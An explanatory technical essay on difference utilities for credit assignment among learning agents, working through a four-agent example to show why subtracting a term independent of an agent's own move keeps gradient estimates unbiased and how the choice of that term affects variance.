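# Difference utilities for credit assignment among learning agents, and why their gradient estimates have zero bias

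## What each agent in a team has to estimate

A difference utility is a reward for one member of a team of learning agents. It equals the whole team's score minus a term that the member's own action cannot change. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed the idea at NASA's Ames Research Center around 2000, as part of a programme they called collective intelligence, and versions of it are still used to train teams of neural networks. It is meant to help each agent work out whether its own action helped when many agents act at once and the team receives a single score.

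An agent here is anything that picks from a set of options and adjusts its picks in response to a number. In *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Bagnell and Ng imagine a city's traffic signals, each deciding for itself when to change colour, with performance measured by the total traffic that all the signals let through. In Ben-Gal and Tong's *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), several language models answer the same question, a router picks one answer, and only that answer earns a reward, from which all the models must learn.

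This difficulty is usually called the credit assignment problem. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as identifying what each agent's action contributed to the global reward, and treats an efficient solution for large teams as an open question. *COSAC* (2026) describes credit as underdetermined when a team shares one reward, because many ways of dividing that reward fit it equally well. In *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2024) distinguish this problem from the problem of deciding which of many earlier moments deserves the credit for a delayed reward. The timing problem disappears if every agent acts once and the reward follows immediately, so the problem of dividing credit among agents is easiest to see in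 that case.

### The team, its score and its strategies

The agents are numbered 1 to n. The move of agent i is xᵢ, the moves of all the agents together are x, and the moves of everyone except agent i are x₋ᵢ. The world utility G(x) is the team's score, and higher is better. In several of the original papers, the goal is to minimise G instead, which flips the signs but doesn't change the reasoning.

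A private utility is the function that one agent learns from, and the team's designer is free to choose it. The obvious choice is to give every agent G itself, which Tumer and Wolpert call a team game in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*. The opposite choice is to reward each agent for its own local results. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) does this because a shared reward enforces cooperation but scales badly to many agents. However, agents that each pursue a local result can work against one another, and Bagnell and Ng concede that their learner trained only on local rewards is not guaranteed to reach the best outcome for the team. In a team game, every agent is at least learning to increase G.

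While it is learning, each agent i holds a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability qᵢ(xᵢ) to each possible move xᵢ, and draws its move according to those probabilities. All the agents draw at the same moment, without seeing one another's draws, so the probability of a joint move is the product q₁(x₁) · q₂(x₂) · … · qₙ(xₙ). A joint distribution of this form is called a product distribution. Macready and Wolpert point out in *Distributed Constrained Optimization with Semicoordinate Transformations* that this independence holds only within a round. Across rounds, the strategies come to depend on one another because each agent revises its own in response to results that the others helped to produce.

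A small team makes all this concrete. Four agents each choose 0 or 1, and the score is

G = 2x₁ + 4x₁x₂ + 10(x₂ + x₃ + x₄).

Agents 2, 3 and 4 toss fair coins. Agent 1 adds 2 points by playing 1 instead of 0, and another 4 if agent 2 also plays 1. The table lists every situation agent 1 can face.

| x₂ | x₃ + x₄ | Probability | G if x₁ = 0 | G if x₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 2 |
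| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 10 | 12 |
| 0 | 2 | 1/8 | 20 | 22 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 10 | 16 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 20 | 26 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/8 | 30 | 36 |

Reading across a row gives the effect of agent 1's own move, which is 2 or 6 points and 4 on average. Reading down a column gives the effect of the other agents' coins, which can change the score by more than 30 points. Agent 1 has to estimate the first effect, but it sees only one cell per round, never both ends of a row.

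### Only the differences between moves matter

Learning, for an agent with a mixed strategy, means moving probability from worse moves to better ones. Let E[G | xᵢ] stand for the average score when agent i plays xᵢ and the others draw from their strategies. The team's expected score is then

E[G] = Σ qᵢ(xᵢ) · E[G | xᵢ],

with the sum running over agent i's moves. The other agents draw without regard to agent i, so E[G | xᵢ] does not depend on agent i's probabilities, and the expected score changes with qᵢ(xᵢ) at the rate E[G | xᵢ]. The list of these rates, one per move, is agent i's gradient: the direction in which a small change to its strategy raises the expected score fastest.

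Agent i cannot follow this direction unmodified, because its probabilities must add up to one. For agent 1, the entries are 15 for move 0 and 19 for move 1, so a step along them would raise both probabilities. In *Distributed Control by Lagrangian Steepest Descent*, Wolpert, Bieniawski and Bandari (2004) therefore subtract the mean of all the entries from each entry. Here the mean is 17, which leaves −2 for move 0 and +2 for move 1, so a step raises the probability of move 1 by as much as it lowers that of move 0.

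If we add 100 points to every score, the entries become 115 and 119 and the mean becomes 117, but the step is still −2 and +2. Adding a constant leaves the step unchanged for any number of moves, because each entry minus the mean equals the average of E[G | xᵢ] − E[G | xᵢ′] over all moves xᵢ′. Agent 1 therefore needs to know only that its second move is worth 4 more than its first, not that they are worth 15 and 19.

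The algorithms in these two papers also include a bonus for keeping the strategy spread out, whose weight T (the temperature) shrinks as the search goes on. The bonus adds −T ln qᵢ(xᵢ) to each entry of the gradient. An agent knows its own probabilities exactly, so it doesn't need to estimate this term. Macready and Wolpert also use an update in which the agent sets its probabilities in one step, making them proportional to exp(E[G | xᵢ]/T). Adding a constant to every score multiplies all of these exponentials by the same factor, which cancels when they are rescaled to sum to one. Under either rule, a designer can shift all of an agent's expected scores by the same amount without changing how the agent should update its strategy, and difference utilities use this freedom.

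### Averaging the scores that follow each move

An agent that knew the formula for G and everyone's strategies could calculate the differences. As Wolpert and colleagues note, an agent often lacks one or both, and then it has to sample. The team holds its strategies fixed and plays a block of L rounds. Agent i groups the L scores by the move it made in each round, averages each group, and uses these averages in place of the true values E[G | xᵢ]. Every agent can use the same block, grouping the scores by its own moves, and the team only has to broadcast the scores.

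The comparison between piles is fair because the moves within a round are independent. The other three agents were tossing the same coins whatever agent 1 played, so on average the piles differ only because of agent 1's move. If agent 2 had been copying agent 1, the average scores would have been 26 and 10, and agent 1 would have attributed the difference of 16 to its own move, even though 12 of those points came from agent 2's change of behaviour.

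The bias of such an estimate is the difference between its average over many repeated blocks and the true value. Its variance measures how much it scatters from one block to the next. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so accurate steps require both to be small. Averaging the raw scores for each move gives the right differences on average, so the estimate is unbiased. Subtracting any term that does not depend on the agent's own move leaves it unbiased, though showing this takes a short proof.

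That leaves the variance. The rounds in a pile are independent draws, so the average of a pile has the variance of a single score divided by the number of scores in it. The two piles come from different rounds, so the variance of the difference is the sum

Var(G | xᵢ)/L(xᵢ) + Var(G | xᵢ′)/L(xᵢ′),

where L(xᵢ) counts the rounds in which agent i played xᵢ.

Suppose that in a block of 25 rounds agent 1 has played move 1 five times and move 0 twenty times. After move 0 the score is 10(x₂ + x₃ + x₄). A fair coin worth c points has variance c²/4, so three coins worth 10 each give 75. After move 1 agent 2's coin is worth 14, because the bonus for matching is now live, and the variance is (196 + 100 + 100)/4 = 99. The estimated difference therefore has variance

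99/5 + 75/20 = 19.8 + 3.75 = 23.55,

a standard deviation of about 4.9. The quantity that agent 1 is after is 4. Its typical error is larger than the thing it is measuring, and in roughly one block out of five the estimate will have the wrong sign and push agent 1 towards the worse move.

Most of the variance comes from the move that agent 1 rarely tries, which contributes 19.8 of the 23.55. Trying both moves about equally often would help somewhat. With 13 plays of move 1 and 12 of move 0, the standard deviation falls to 3.7, which is still nearly the size of the signal. Longer blocks also help, but the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of rounds. Getting the standard deviation down to 1 at the original proportions takes nearly 600 rounds, and the other agents have to keep their strategies fixed throughout, for a single step. Wolpert and colleagues say that block sampling,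 their own method, can be prohibitively slow because its estimates have high variance and so need large blocks.

### Why a larger team makes it worse

If a fifth agent joins the example with its own coin worth 10 points, agent 1's true difference is still 4. But the variance of every score rises by 25, which raises the variance of agent 1's estimate by 25/5 + 25/20 = 6.25. Each further agent adds the same amount. In a team of 100, the estimate has a variance of about 624 and a standard deviation of 25, more than six times the true difference of 4. Reporting the average contribution per agent instead of the total doesn't help, because it shrinks the difference and the noise by the same factor.

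Wolpert and Tumer warned early on, in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, that if every agent in a large system learns from G, the effects of one agent's actions may be "swamped" by all the other processes that determine G. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari explain that an agent has trouble picking out its own effect because the other agents' moves keep varying and affect G about as much as its own do.

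Later work estimates how fast the variance grows with the number of agents. In *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Yang and Liu (2026) write the variance of one agent's gradient estimate as approximately a fixed part, due to the agent's own experimenting, plus N − 1 equal parts, one for each of the other agents. They checked this in a game where they could compute the exact gradient. Each of N agents sends one unit of demand to one of N resources, and all of them share a cost for congestion. The variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500, a 640-fold increase for a team 300 times as large, which is if anything slightly steeper than proportional. Kapoor and colleagues also conclude that the growth is about linear, but they derive an upper bound that allows the agents' contributions to be correlated. The linear rate follows when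 the others' contributions are independent and simply add up, as in the coin example. Correlated contributions could make the variance grow faster.

The language-model teams show the same trend on a small scale. Ben-Gal and Tong write that under a shared reward "each agent's update carries every other agent's luck". They compared the shared reward with a signal that estimates how much the expected reward would drop if one agent's answer were removed. For the agent role they report, this signal had 0.41 times the noise of the shared reward in teams of three, 0.15 times in teams of six and 0.09 times in teams of nine.

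Processing the scores more cleverly cannot remove the problem altogether, and Bagnell and Ng have the most general result on this. Their hard case resembles the running example. It lasts one round, and each agent has two moves, one of which is right and earns a point. The learner sees only the average of the points. With n agents that average can take only n + 1 values, so m rounds can produce at most (n + 1)ᵐ different records, and a learner can reach no more final answers than there are records. But there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of right moves. In the worst case, therefore, any learner restricted to the shared score needs at least about 0.32n/ln(n + 1) rounds to come close to the best play. For 100,000 traffic lights with one trial a day, this formula gives about 2,800 days, or more than seven years. Bagnell and Ng put it on the order of 100,000 days, which leaves out the logarithm. Learners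 that also see each agent's local reward can, under some further assumptions, succeed with a number of trials that grows only as the logarithm of n. To escape the bound, an agent needs information beyond the shared score, such as what the score would have been if it had moved differently while the others moved as they did.

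## The rule that keeps the estimate unbiased

A designer can build some of that information into the number each agent learns from. A difference utility for agent i has the form

gᵢ(x) = G(x) − D(x₋ᵢ),

where the subtracted term D can be any function of the other agents' moves. Each agent can have its own D.

In the four-agent team, D could be 10(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), the score the team would have had if agent 1 had played 0. Subtracting D from the team's score leaves agent 1 with 2x₁ + 4x₁x₂, which is 0 when it plays 0 and either 2 or 6 when it plays 1. Its average drops from 15 to 0 after move 0 and from 19 to 4 after move 1, so the difference between the two averages is still 4. Subtracting any D that doesn't depend on agent 1's move leaves this difference unchanged, provided that the agents draw their moves independently.

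### Why the subtracted term cancels

When agent i plays xᵢ, its average utility is E[G | xᵢ] − E[D | xᵢ]. Write q₋ᵢ(x₋ᵢ) for the probability that the other agents jointly play x₋ᵢ. They draw without regard to agent i, so

E[D | xᵢ] = Σ q₋ᵢ(x₋ᵢ) · D(x₋ᵢ),

with the sum running over the others' joint moves. The right-hand side does not contain xᵢ. It is one number, 15 in the example, whichever move agent i makes. It therefore drops out when we compare two moves:

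E[gᵢ | xᵢ] − E[gᵢ | xᵢ′] = E[G | xᵢ] − E[G | xᵢ′].

This equation relates true averages, but an agent has only samples. As long as a pile holds at least one round, its average has expected value E[gᵢ | xᵢ]. The differences between these averages, and the gradient step built from them, therefore have zero bias.

The choice of D affects only the noise, so D doesn't have to be sensible for the estimate to be unbiased. With D = 1000x₃, agent 1's two averages become −485 and −481, which still differ by 4. But the estimate is too noisy to be useful, because agent 3's coin now changes agent 1's utility by 990 points.

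Many current methods use a version of the estimate that needs no piles. The agent's strategy depends on an adjustable parameter, and after each round the agent multiplies its utility by the slope of the log-probability of the move it just made. Suppose agent 1's parameter is its probability of playing 1, currently 0.2. The slope is then 1/0.2 = 5 after move 1 and −1/0.8 = −1.25 after move 0. Slope times score averages 0.2 · 5 · 19 − 0.8 · 1.25 · 15 = 4, which is the correct gradient. The slope alone averages 0.2 · 5 − 0.8 · 1.25 = 0. This holds for any strategy, because the probabilities always sum to one and so their changes sum to zero. Since D is independent of agent 1's move, the average of slope times D is the average slope times the mean of D, which is zero.

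In *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines*, Wu, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2018) use this step for any action made of several parts that are independent given the current situation. The parts can be the movements of one robot's joints or the actions of a team's members. The subtracted term is called a baseline, and *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) proves that learning from a difference utility amounts to subtracting an unbiased baseline.

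Ben-Gal and Tong prove the result under a weaker condition. The subtracted term can include its own randomness, as long as its average given the agent's move is the same for every move. For example, in their teams of language models, one can remove an agent's answer, let the router pick at random from the rest, and subtract the reward of the answer it picks.

The subtracted term can also be a trained model's prediction, even an inaccurate one. Ben-Gal and Tong point out that their argument is the same for a perfect predictor and an untrained one. But the predictor must not have been fitted to the round being scored, because the agent's own move can then leak into D through the fit. The first term must also remain the real score, G. If a designer replaces G too, and rewards the agent with the difference between two predictions, one of which takes the agent's own answer as input, the proof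 no longer applies and errors in the predictor can bias the gradient.

### When the agent's own move gets into the subtracted term

If D depends on xᵢ, it generally doesn't cancel. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) explains that such a term cannot be moved outside the sum over the agent's own actions, so the sum need not be zero. For example, subtracting 5x₁ from G turns agent 1's advantage of 4 into a disadvantage of 1.

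The mistake of subtracting 5x₁ can be harder to spot in other forms. In a routed team of language models, a natural rule is winner-take-all, which gives the reward only to the agent whose answer the router picked. This rule subtracts from G the reward that arrives when the router picks another agent. How often that happens depends on the agent's own answer, because the router compares the answers.

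Suppose two agents both have the right answer, worth 1 point. The router picks agent 1's answer half the time if agent 1 phrases it plainly and 80% of the time if agent 1 phrases it confidently. The team scores 1 either way, so the true difference between the phrasings is zero. Winner-take-all gives agent 1 an average reward of 0.5 for the plain answer and 0.8 for the confident one, which trains it to sound confident. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the bias always equals the reward that the agent displaces from its competitors. The bias disappears if the router's choice doesn't depend on the answers.

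They also compared the rules in eight small routed systems where they could compute every gradient exactly, and winner-take-all ended below the shared reward in all eight. Their evidence from actual language models is weaker, because they predicted a measurable bias there but could not statistically distinguish it from zero.

### Why no other utility has the guarantee

Suppose a designer proposes some other private utility g, and suppose it preserves agent i's differences whatever the other agents do:

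E[g | xᵢ] − E[g | xᵢ′] = E[G | xᵢ] − E[G | xᵢ′]

for every pair of moves and every q₋ᵢ. Then g must be a difference utility.

To see this, let the others play one fixed joint move a in every round. Nothing is random any more except agent i's own move, so each average is a single value and the condition becomes g(xᵢ, a) − g(xᵢ′, a) = G(xᵢ, a) − G(xᵢ′, a). Rearranging gives

g(xᵢ, a) − G(xᵢ, a) = g(xᵢ′, a) − G(xᵢ′, a).

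So while the others play a, g − G has the same value, −D(a), for all of agent i's moves. This is true for every joint move a of the other agents, so g(x) = G(x) − D(x₋ᵢ) for every x.

The agents in these algorithms never play a fixed move, because the bonus for keeping strategies spread out holds every probability above zero. A designer might therefore require g to work only for strictly mixed strategies, hoping that this weaker requirement allows more utilities.

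Let h(x₋ᵢ) be the amount by which g − G changes when agent i switches from xᵢ′ to xᵢ. The weaker condition requires only that h average zero whenever the other agents' strategies are strictly mixed, but this still forces h to be zero everywhere. To see why, let a be any combination of the others' moves, and suppose each of them plays its part of a with probability 1 − ε and spreads the remaining ε over all its other moves. The probability that at least one of them departs from a is at most (n − 1)ε. If M is the largest absolute value of h, which exists because there are finitely many moves, the average of h is within 2M(n − 1)ε of h(a). The average is zero, so |h(a)| ≤ 2M(n − 1)ε for every positive ε. Hence h(a) = 0, as in the previous case.

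The phrase "whatever the others do" is essential, because plenty of other utilities are unbiased for one particular behaviour of the others. Suppose agent 1 gets a fixed 4 points for playing 1 and nothing for playing 0. While agent 2 tosses a fair coin, this utility has exactly the right difference between the two actions and no noise, so in that case it is better than the raw score and most difference utilities.

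But agent 2 is also learning. Playing 1 adds at least 10 points, so agent 2 will drift toward that move. Once it plays 1 with probability 0.9, agent 1's true advantage is 2 + 4 · 0.9 = 5.6, but the flat payment is still 4. In this game the error only slows agent 1's learning, because the payment still has the right sign. If agent 1's part of the score were 6x₁ − 8x₁x₂ instead, the correct flat payment against a fair coin would be 2. The true advantage would fall to −2 as agent 2 settled on move 1, so agent 1 would keep learning the wrong move.

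A utility that is not a difference utility can be unbiased by coincidence, but not throughout any region of strategies, however small. The average of h is a polynomial in the other agents' probabilities, and a polynomial that is zero throughout such a region is zero everywhere. In the original example, the utility is unbiased only when agent 2 plays 1 with probability exactly one half.

The proof needs a qualification for neural networks. It assumes that the agent needs the difference between every pair of its moves, but an agent with few parameters may need less. Suppose an agent has three moves and a single parameter, which shifts probability from the third move to the first and leaves the second at one third. A 5-point bonus for the second move changes the differences between moves but doesn't affect the gradient with respect to that parameter, whatever the other agents do. Ben-Gal and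 Tong run into the same issue in a related converse. If every move has its own free probability in every situation, they conclude, zero bias implies that the subtracted term has the same average for every move. This implication can fail for a language model, which reuses the same parameters across situations. For such agents, difference utilities are still safe but may not be the only safe choice.

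### The same rearrangement in game theory

Game theorists know the forward and converse arguments in a different form. Arditti, Como and Fagnani (2020), in *Separable Games*, call a game non-strategic if no player's payoff depends on that player's own action, and they call two games strategically equivalent if they differ only by a non-strategic game. In an exact potential game, a single function φ, the potential, changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever only that player changes its action. Equivalently, by the rearrangement used above, each player's payoff minus φ does not depend on that player's own action.

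So a team in which every agent has a difference utility is an exact potential game with potential G. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) defines potential games this way, as the games strategically equivalent to those in which everyone has the same payoff. The subtracted terms are the non-strategic part. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) removes that part by shifting each player's payoffs so that they average zero over the player's own options, whatever moves the opponents make.

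The connection is useful because, as Arditti and colleagues note, strategic equivalence preserves Nash equilibria, the joint strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. If we give the agents difference utilities, even a different D for each, the team game keeps the same equilibria. The agents can still get stuck at a poor equilibrium, as they could when they all learned from G.

### What the original papers claim

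The claim that only difference utilities qualify goes back to Wolpert's *Product Distribution Field Theory* (2003), a physics paper in which the score is an energy to minimise and the private utilities are "Hamiltonians". Wolpert concludes that a replacement for the team's energy function leaves all the differences between an agent's moves unchanged, whatever the strategies, if and only if it is a difference Hamiltonian. By restricting attention to these, Wolpert writes, "we guarantee that the bias equals 0".

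Macready and Wolpert repeat the claim in Appendix B of their 2008 paper, where they call it straightforward to verify and add that difference utilities are the only ones guaranteed to have zero bias for all q₋ᵢ. Neither paper writes out a proof of this second claim. Their argument for zero bias is also incomplete. They observe that the average of the estimated step does not depend on D and conclude that the bias must be zero, but this shows only that the bias is the same for every D. The argument also needs the fact that the raw score, which is the case D = 0, gives an unbiased estimate.

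Equation 35 of the 2008 paper, which defines the error that a good utility should minimise, contains a more serious slip. As printed, it compares the step estimated from samples of gⁱ with the exact step for gⁱ itself. By that standard every utility is unbiased, because a sample average is an unbiased estimate of the mean of whatever is sampled. Difference utilities therefore cannot be the only unbiased ones. A utility that always equals zero would even be perfect by this standard, with no bias and no variance, although an agent could learn nothing from it.

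The target should be the exact step for G, as it is in the 2003 paper. With that correction the claim is true, for the reason given above. The error doesn't affect the rest of the appendix, because Macready and Wolpert then choose only among difference utilities, for which the exact steps for gⁱ and G are the same.

### What zero bias leaves untouched

Subtracting a function of the other agents' moves adds no bias, but it doesn't correct errors in the score itself. Suppose a faulty counter adds 3 points whenever agent 1 plays 1. Averaging the recorded scores then gives agent 1 an advantage of 7 instead of 4, and subtracting any such function leaves it at 7. Similarly, if the score measures the wrong thing, agents with difference utilities will still learn to increase it, probably faster than agents that learn from the score directly.

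The level of an agent's utility also no longer measures how well the team is doing, so a designer has to look at G for that. When agent 1 tosses a fair coin like the others, the team averages 17 points and agent 1's utility, with the subtraction from the start of this example, averages 2. If agents 3 and 4 then stop tossing coins and always play 0, the team's average falls by 10 points, but agent 1's average utility stays at 2.

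The result covers the estimated differences and any update that is linear in them, such as the gradient step. It doesn't extend to the exponential update, in which an agent sets its probabilities in one step. Suppose the temperature is 4 and the true advantage of one move over another is 4, so the agent should play the better move with probability 0.73. If its estimate of the advantage is 0 half the time and 8 the other half, the estimate is unbiased, but the resulting probabilities are 0.50 and 0.88, which average 0.69. Wolpert warned of such distortions in the update that the earlier collective-intelligence experiments had used. Reducing the noise reduces the distortion, which is another reason to choose D well.

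### When the moves are not independent

The cancellation relied on the others' moves having the same distribution whatever agent i plays. Suppose instead that agents 1 and 2 see the same fair coin flip before each round, and both play 1 on heads and 0 on tails. Agent 2's move then always matches agent 1's, but agent 2 is following the coin and would play the same move even if agent 1 changed its own.

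The effect of agent 1's move alone is still 4, because switching from 0 to 1 would add 6 points on heads and 2 on tails. But the averages no longer give this value, and the estimate now depends on which term is subtracted.

| What agent 1 averages | Estimated difference, independent moves | Estimated difference, shared coin |
|---|---|---|
| G | 4 | 16 |
| G minus the score with x₁ = 0 | 4 | 6 |
| G minus the score with x₁ = 1 | 4 | 2 |

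Ten points of the raw score's 12-point error are agent 2's own contribution, which now arrives only when agent 1 plays 1. Subtracting the score with x₁ = 0 removes those ten points, because that score averages 20 after move 1 and 10 after move 0. The remaining error of 2 comes from the interaction between the two agents. Agent 1 plays 1 only when agent 2 does too, so playing 1 always adds 6 points and never 2. The 6 correctly measures only how much the team would have lost if agent 1 had played 0 in the rounds where it played 1. Subtracting the score with x₁ = 1 instead gives 2, which is how much the team would have gained if agent 1 had played 1 in the rounds where it played 0.

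More samples won't help, because the averages converge to the wrong value. But if agent 1 sometimes departs from the coin at random, it can compare its moves separately within the heads rounds and within the tails rounds. It will find differences of 6 and 2, which average to the correct 4. This works because the moves are independent once we know how the coin fell. For this reason Wu and colleagues require independence only given the current state, and Ben-Gal and Tong only given everything the agents have already seen.

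Macready and Wolpert reach the same result by redefining the agents. In their construction, a supervisory agent draws which of several games to play, and each game has its own set of players. Here the coin would be the supervisor, and agent 1 would become two agents, one that acts on heads and one that acts on tails. All of these agents draw independently, so the theorem applies to each, as long as each tries both moves. The true differences for the two new agents are 3 and 1, since each one's move counts in only half of the rounds, and they add up to the 4.

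The correct remedy is different if agent 2 actually watches agent 1 and copies it. Agent 1's move is then worth 16 points to the team, because it also causes agent 2's move. The raw score G gives the right answer, but subtracting the score with x₁ = 0 and agent 2's move held fixed gives 6, so a difference utility can introduce a bias that G did not have. Wu and colleagues' rule for such cases is that the subtracted term can depend on any part of the joint action that the agent's own part does not influence. For agent 1, that means the moves of agents 3 and 4. Subtracting 10(x₃ + x₄) removes the noise from their coins and leaves the difference at 16.

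In teams of language models, one model often reads what another has written. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) explicitly requires the counterfactual reward it subtracts to be independent of what the agent wrote in the current run. If a planner hands its plan to a solver, a reward computed from the solver's reply to that plan does not meet this requirement, because the plan influenced the reply.

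## Choosing what to subtract to reduce noise

Difference utilities add no bias, so the expected squared error of an agent's gradient estimate equals its variance. The best term to subtract is therefore the one that minimizes this variance.

Two choices of D have names. The wonderful life utility (WLU) subtracts the score the team would have had if agent i had played some fixed move c:

WLUᵢ(x) = G(x) − G(c, x₋ᵢ).

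Putting c in place of the agent's actual move is called clamping. The name alludes to the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, whose hero sees what his town would have been like without him. The aristocrat utility (AU) subtracts a weighted average of the scores over all the moves the agent could have made:

AUᵢ(x) = G(x) − Σ w(xᵢ′) · G(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ),

where the weights w add up to one. Tumer and Wolpert say the name loosely reflects the comparison between the agent's actual action and an average one. WLU is the special case of AU that puts all the weight on c, so choosing between them comes down to choosing weights.

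### The subtraction with the least noise

Macready and Wolpert derive the best weights in Appendix B of their paper. They hold fixed the moves that agent i made during a block, which fixes the counts L(xᵢ), and ask how much the estimated step would vary if the other agents redrew their moves.

Apart from the bonus term, which adds no noise, the step for each move is the average of that move's pile minus the mean of all the pile averages. If the agent has m moves, each pile average enters its own component of the step with coefficient 1 − 1/m and each of the other m − 1 components with coefficient −1/m. The piles come from different rounds, so their variances add, each multiplied by its squared coefficient. Over all the components, the squared coefficients for one pile sum to

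(1 − 1/m)² + (m − 1)/m² = (m − 1)/m.

A pile average has variance Var(g | xᵢ)/L(xᵢ), so the total variance of the step is

(m − 1)/m · Σ Var(g | xᵢ)/L(xᵢ).

The designer can influence only the sum. With two moves, this sum is the variance of the estimated difference. That variance was 23.55 for agent 1 when it learned from the raw score.

To find the D that minimises the sum, Macready and Wolpert use the fact that a variance is half the average squared difference between two independent draws. Let a and b be two joint moves of the other agents. The sum is then half the average, over all such pairs, of

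Σ [G(xᵢ, a) − G(xᵢ, b) − (D(a) − D(b))]² / L(xᵢ).

For a given pair, the score differences G(xᵢ, a) − G(xᵢ, b) are fixed numbers, one for each of agent i's moves. The designer picks a single number, D(a) − D(b), that should be as close as possible to all of them, with each squared miss counting in proportion to 1/L(xᵢ). The best such number is the average of the score differences with weights proportional to 1/L(xᵢ). One function achieves this for every pair at once:

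D*(x₋ᵢ) = Σ w(xᵢ) · G(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ), with w(xᵢ) = (1/L(xᵢ)) / Σ (1/L(xᵢ′)).

The least noisy difference utility is therefore AU with weights inversely proportional to the counts.

Because D* is best for each pair separately, it doesn't matter how likely the pairs are, so the agent doesn't need to know the other agents' strategies. Macready and Wolpert note that D* is still optimal if we judge it by the worst strategies the others could have.

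The cost of subtracting something else has a simple form too. For any D, the sum exceeds its minimum by

(Σ 1/L(xᵢ)) · Var(D − D*).

There are no cross terms, because the deviations G(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − D*(x₋ᵢ), weighted by 1/L(xᵢ), add up to zero for every x₋ᵢ. An error in D adds noise if it varies with the other agents' moves, but not if it is constant.

The weights use counts of the agent's own moves, but they don't break the rule that D cannot depend on the agent's own move, because every round in the block gets the same weights. Once we fix the agent's list of moves, D* is a single function of the others' moves, and its average is the same in every pile.

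The estimate that multiplies each round's utility by the slope of the log-probability is more easily biased by weights computed from counts, because the slopes and the counts vary together from block to block. If agent 1 recomputed the weights from the counts of each 25-round block, this estimate would average 4.16 instead of 4. Using the agent's probabilities instead of its counts removes the bias. Macready and Wolpert suggest the same replacement of L(xᵢ) with qᵢ(xᵢ)L for problems with too many terms to store and for moves that never occurred in a block.

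### Why rare moves get the most weight

In the block of 25 rounds, agent 1 played move 1 five times and move 0 twenty times. The best weights are proportional to the inverse counts, 1/5 and 1/20, which gives 0.8 on move 1 and 0.2 on move 0. Agent 1 should therefore mostly subtract the score the team would have had under move 1, the move it played less often. Comparing an action with the agent's usual behaviour, which is perhaps more natural, would reverse the weights to 0.2 on move 1 and 0.8 on move 0.

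This is because noise affects the average of a small pile of rounds more. An average of five rounds has four times the variance of an average of twenty equally noisy rounds. Subtracting something close to the score under move 1 leaves little noise in the rounds where agent 1 played move 1. More noise remains in the other rounds, but that pile is larger, so averaging can remove more of it.

To see this in numbers, let δ = 2 + 4x₂ be the amount that move 1 adds in a given round. It is either 2 or 6, with mean 4 and variance 4. If D puts weight w on move 1, agent 1's utility is (1 − w)δ when it plays 1 and −wδ when it plays 0. The coins of agents 3 and 4 have dropped out. The variance of the estimated difference is

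4(1 − w)²/5 + 4w²/20 = 0.16 + (w − 0.8)².

| What agent 1 learns from | Weight on move 1 | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU, inverse-count weights | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| WLU, clamped to the rare move | 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| AU, uniform weights | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| AU, weights equal to the agent's own probabilities | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| WLU, clamped to the common move | 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
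| G | none | 23.55 | 4.85 |

The mean difference is 4 in every row. The lowest variance, 0.16, is 4/25, which is what agent 1 would get if it could see the score under both of its moves in all 25 rounds and average the resulting values of δ. The two estimates are identical because, with inverse-count weights, each pile contributes its average δ in proportion to its size.

When the agent plays the clamped move, its WLU is zero whatever the others do, so it can learn only from the other rounds. Clamping to the rare move loses five rounds and averages δ over the remaining twenty, for a variance of 4/20 = 0.20. If the common move is clamped instead, only five rounds remain and the variance rises to 4/5 = 0.80. This is why Macready and Wolpert recommend clamping to the agent's least likely move.

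Wolpert had earlier described both simpler weightings as approximations to the optimum. Uniform weights are correct if the agent plays all its moves equally often. The optimum approaches a single clamped move as that move's count goes to zero, because its inverse count becomes much larger than the others.

The weights matter much less than subtracting something that tracks the other agents' coins. Even the worst choice of clamp cuts the variance from 23.55 to 0.80, and better weights can remove only another 0.64. The weights matter only to the extent that the value of the agent's move depends on what the others do. Without the 4x₁x₂ term in the score, δ would always be 2, and all five difference utilities in the table would have no noise. In the team of 100, the first five variances are the same as here, but the variance under G is about 624.

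Rajnarayan and Wolpert (2008) emphasise in *Bias-Variance Trade-offs* that a small bias can be worth accepting if it removes a lot of variance. For example, multiplying the estimated difference by a factor below one biases it toward zero but makes it less noisy. For the raw score, the best factor is about 0.4, which lowers the expected squared error from 23.55 to 9.5. But accepting bias gains little once a good subtraction has removed most of the noise. For the inverse-count AU, the best factor is 0.99, which lowers the error only from 0.160 to 0.158.

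### Where clamping to the rarest move can fail

AU with the best weights can never be noisier than G, because subtracting nothing is one of the options in the minimisation. WLU has no such guarantee. Macready and Wolpert present it as easier to compute than AU and still less noisy than G, which is true in the running example but not in every game.

Suppose two agents earn 10 points if they choose the same number and nothing otherwise. Agent 2 tosses a fair coin, and agent 1 has played each of its two moves 12 times. The score after either move is 0 or 10, with variance 25, so the estimate from raw scores has variance 25/12 + 25/12 = 4.2. WLU clamped to 0 is always zero after move 0 and either 10 or −10 after move 1, so its estimate has variance 100/12 = 8.3, twice as much. The best AU subtracts the average of the scores under the two moves, which is always 5, so no subtraction can reduce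 the noise here. Clamping helps when the other agents' moves shift the scores of agent i's options in the same direction, as the coins do in the four-agent team, but in this game agent 2's coin shifts them in opposite directions.

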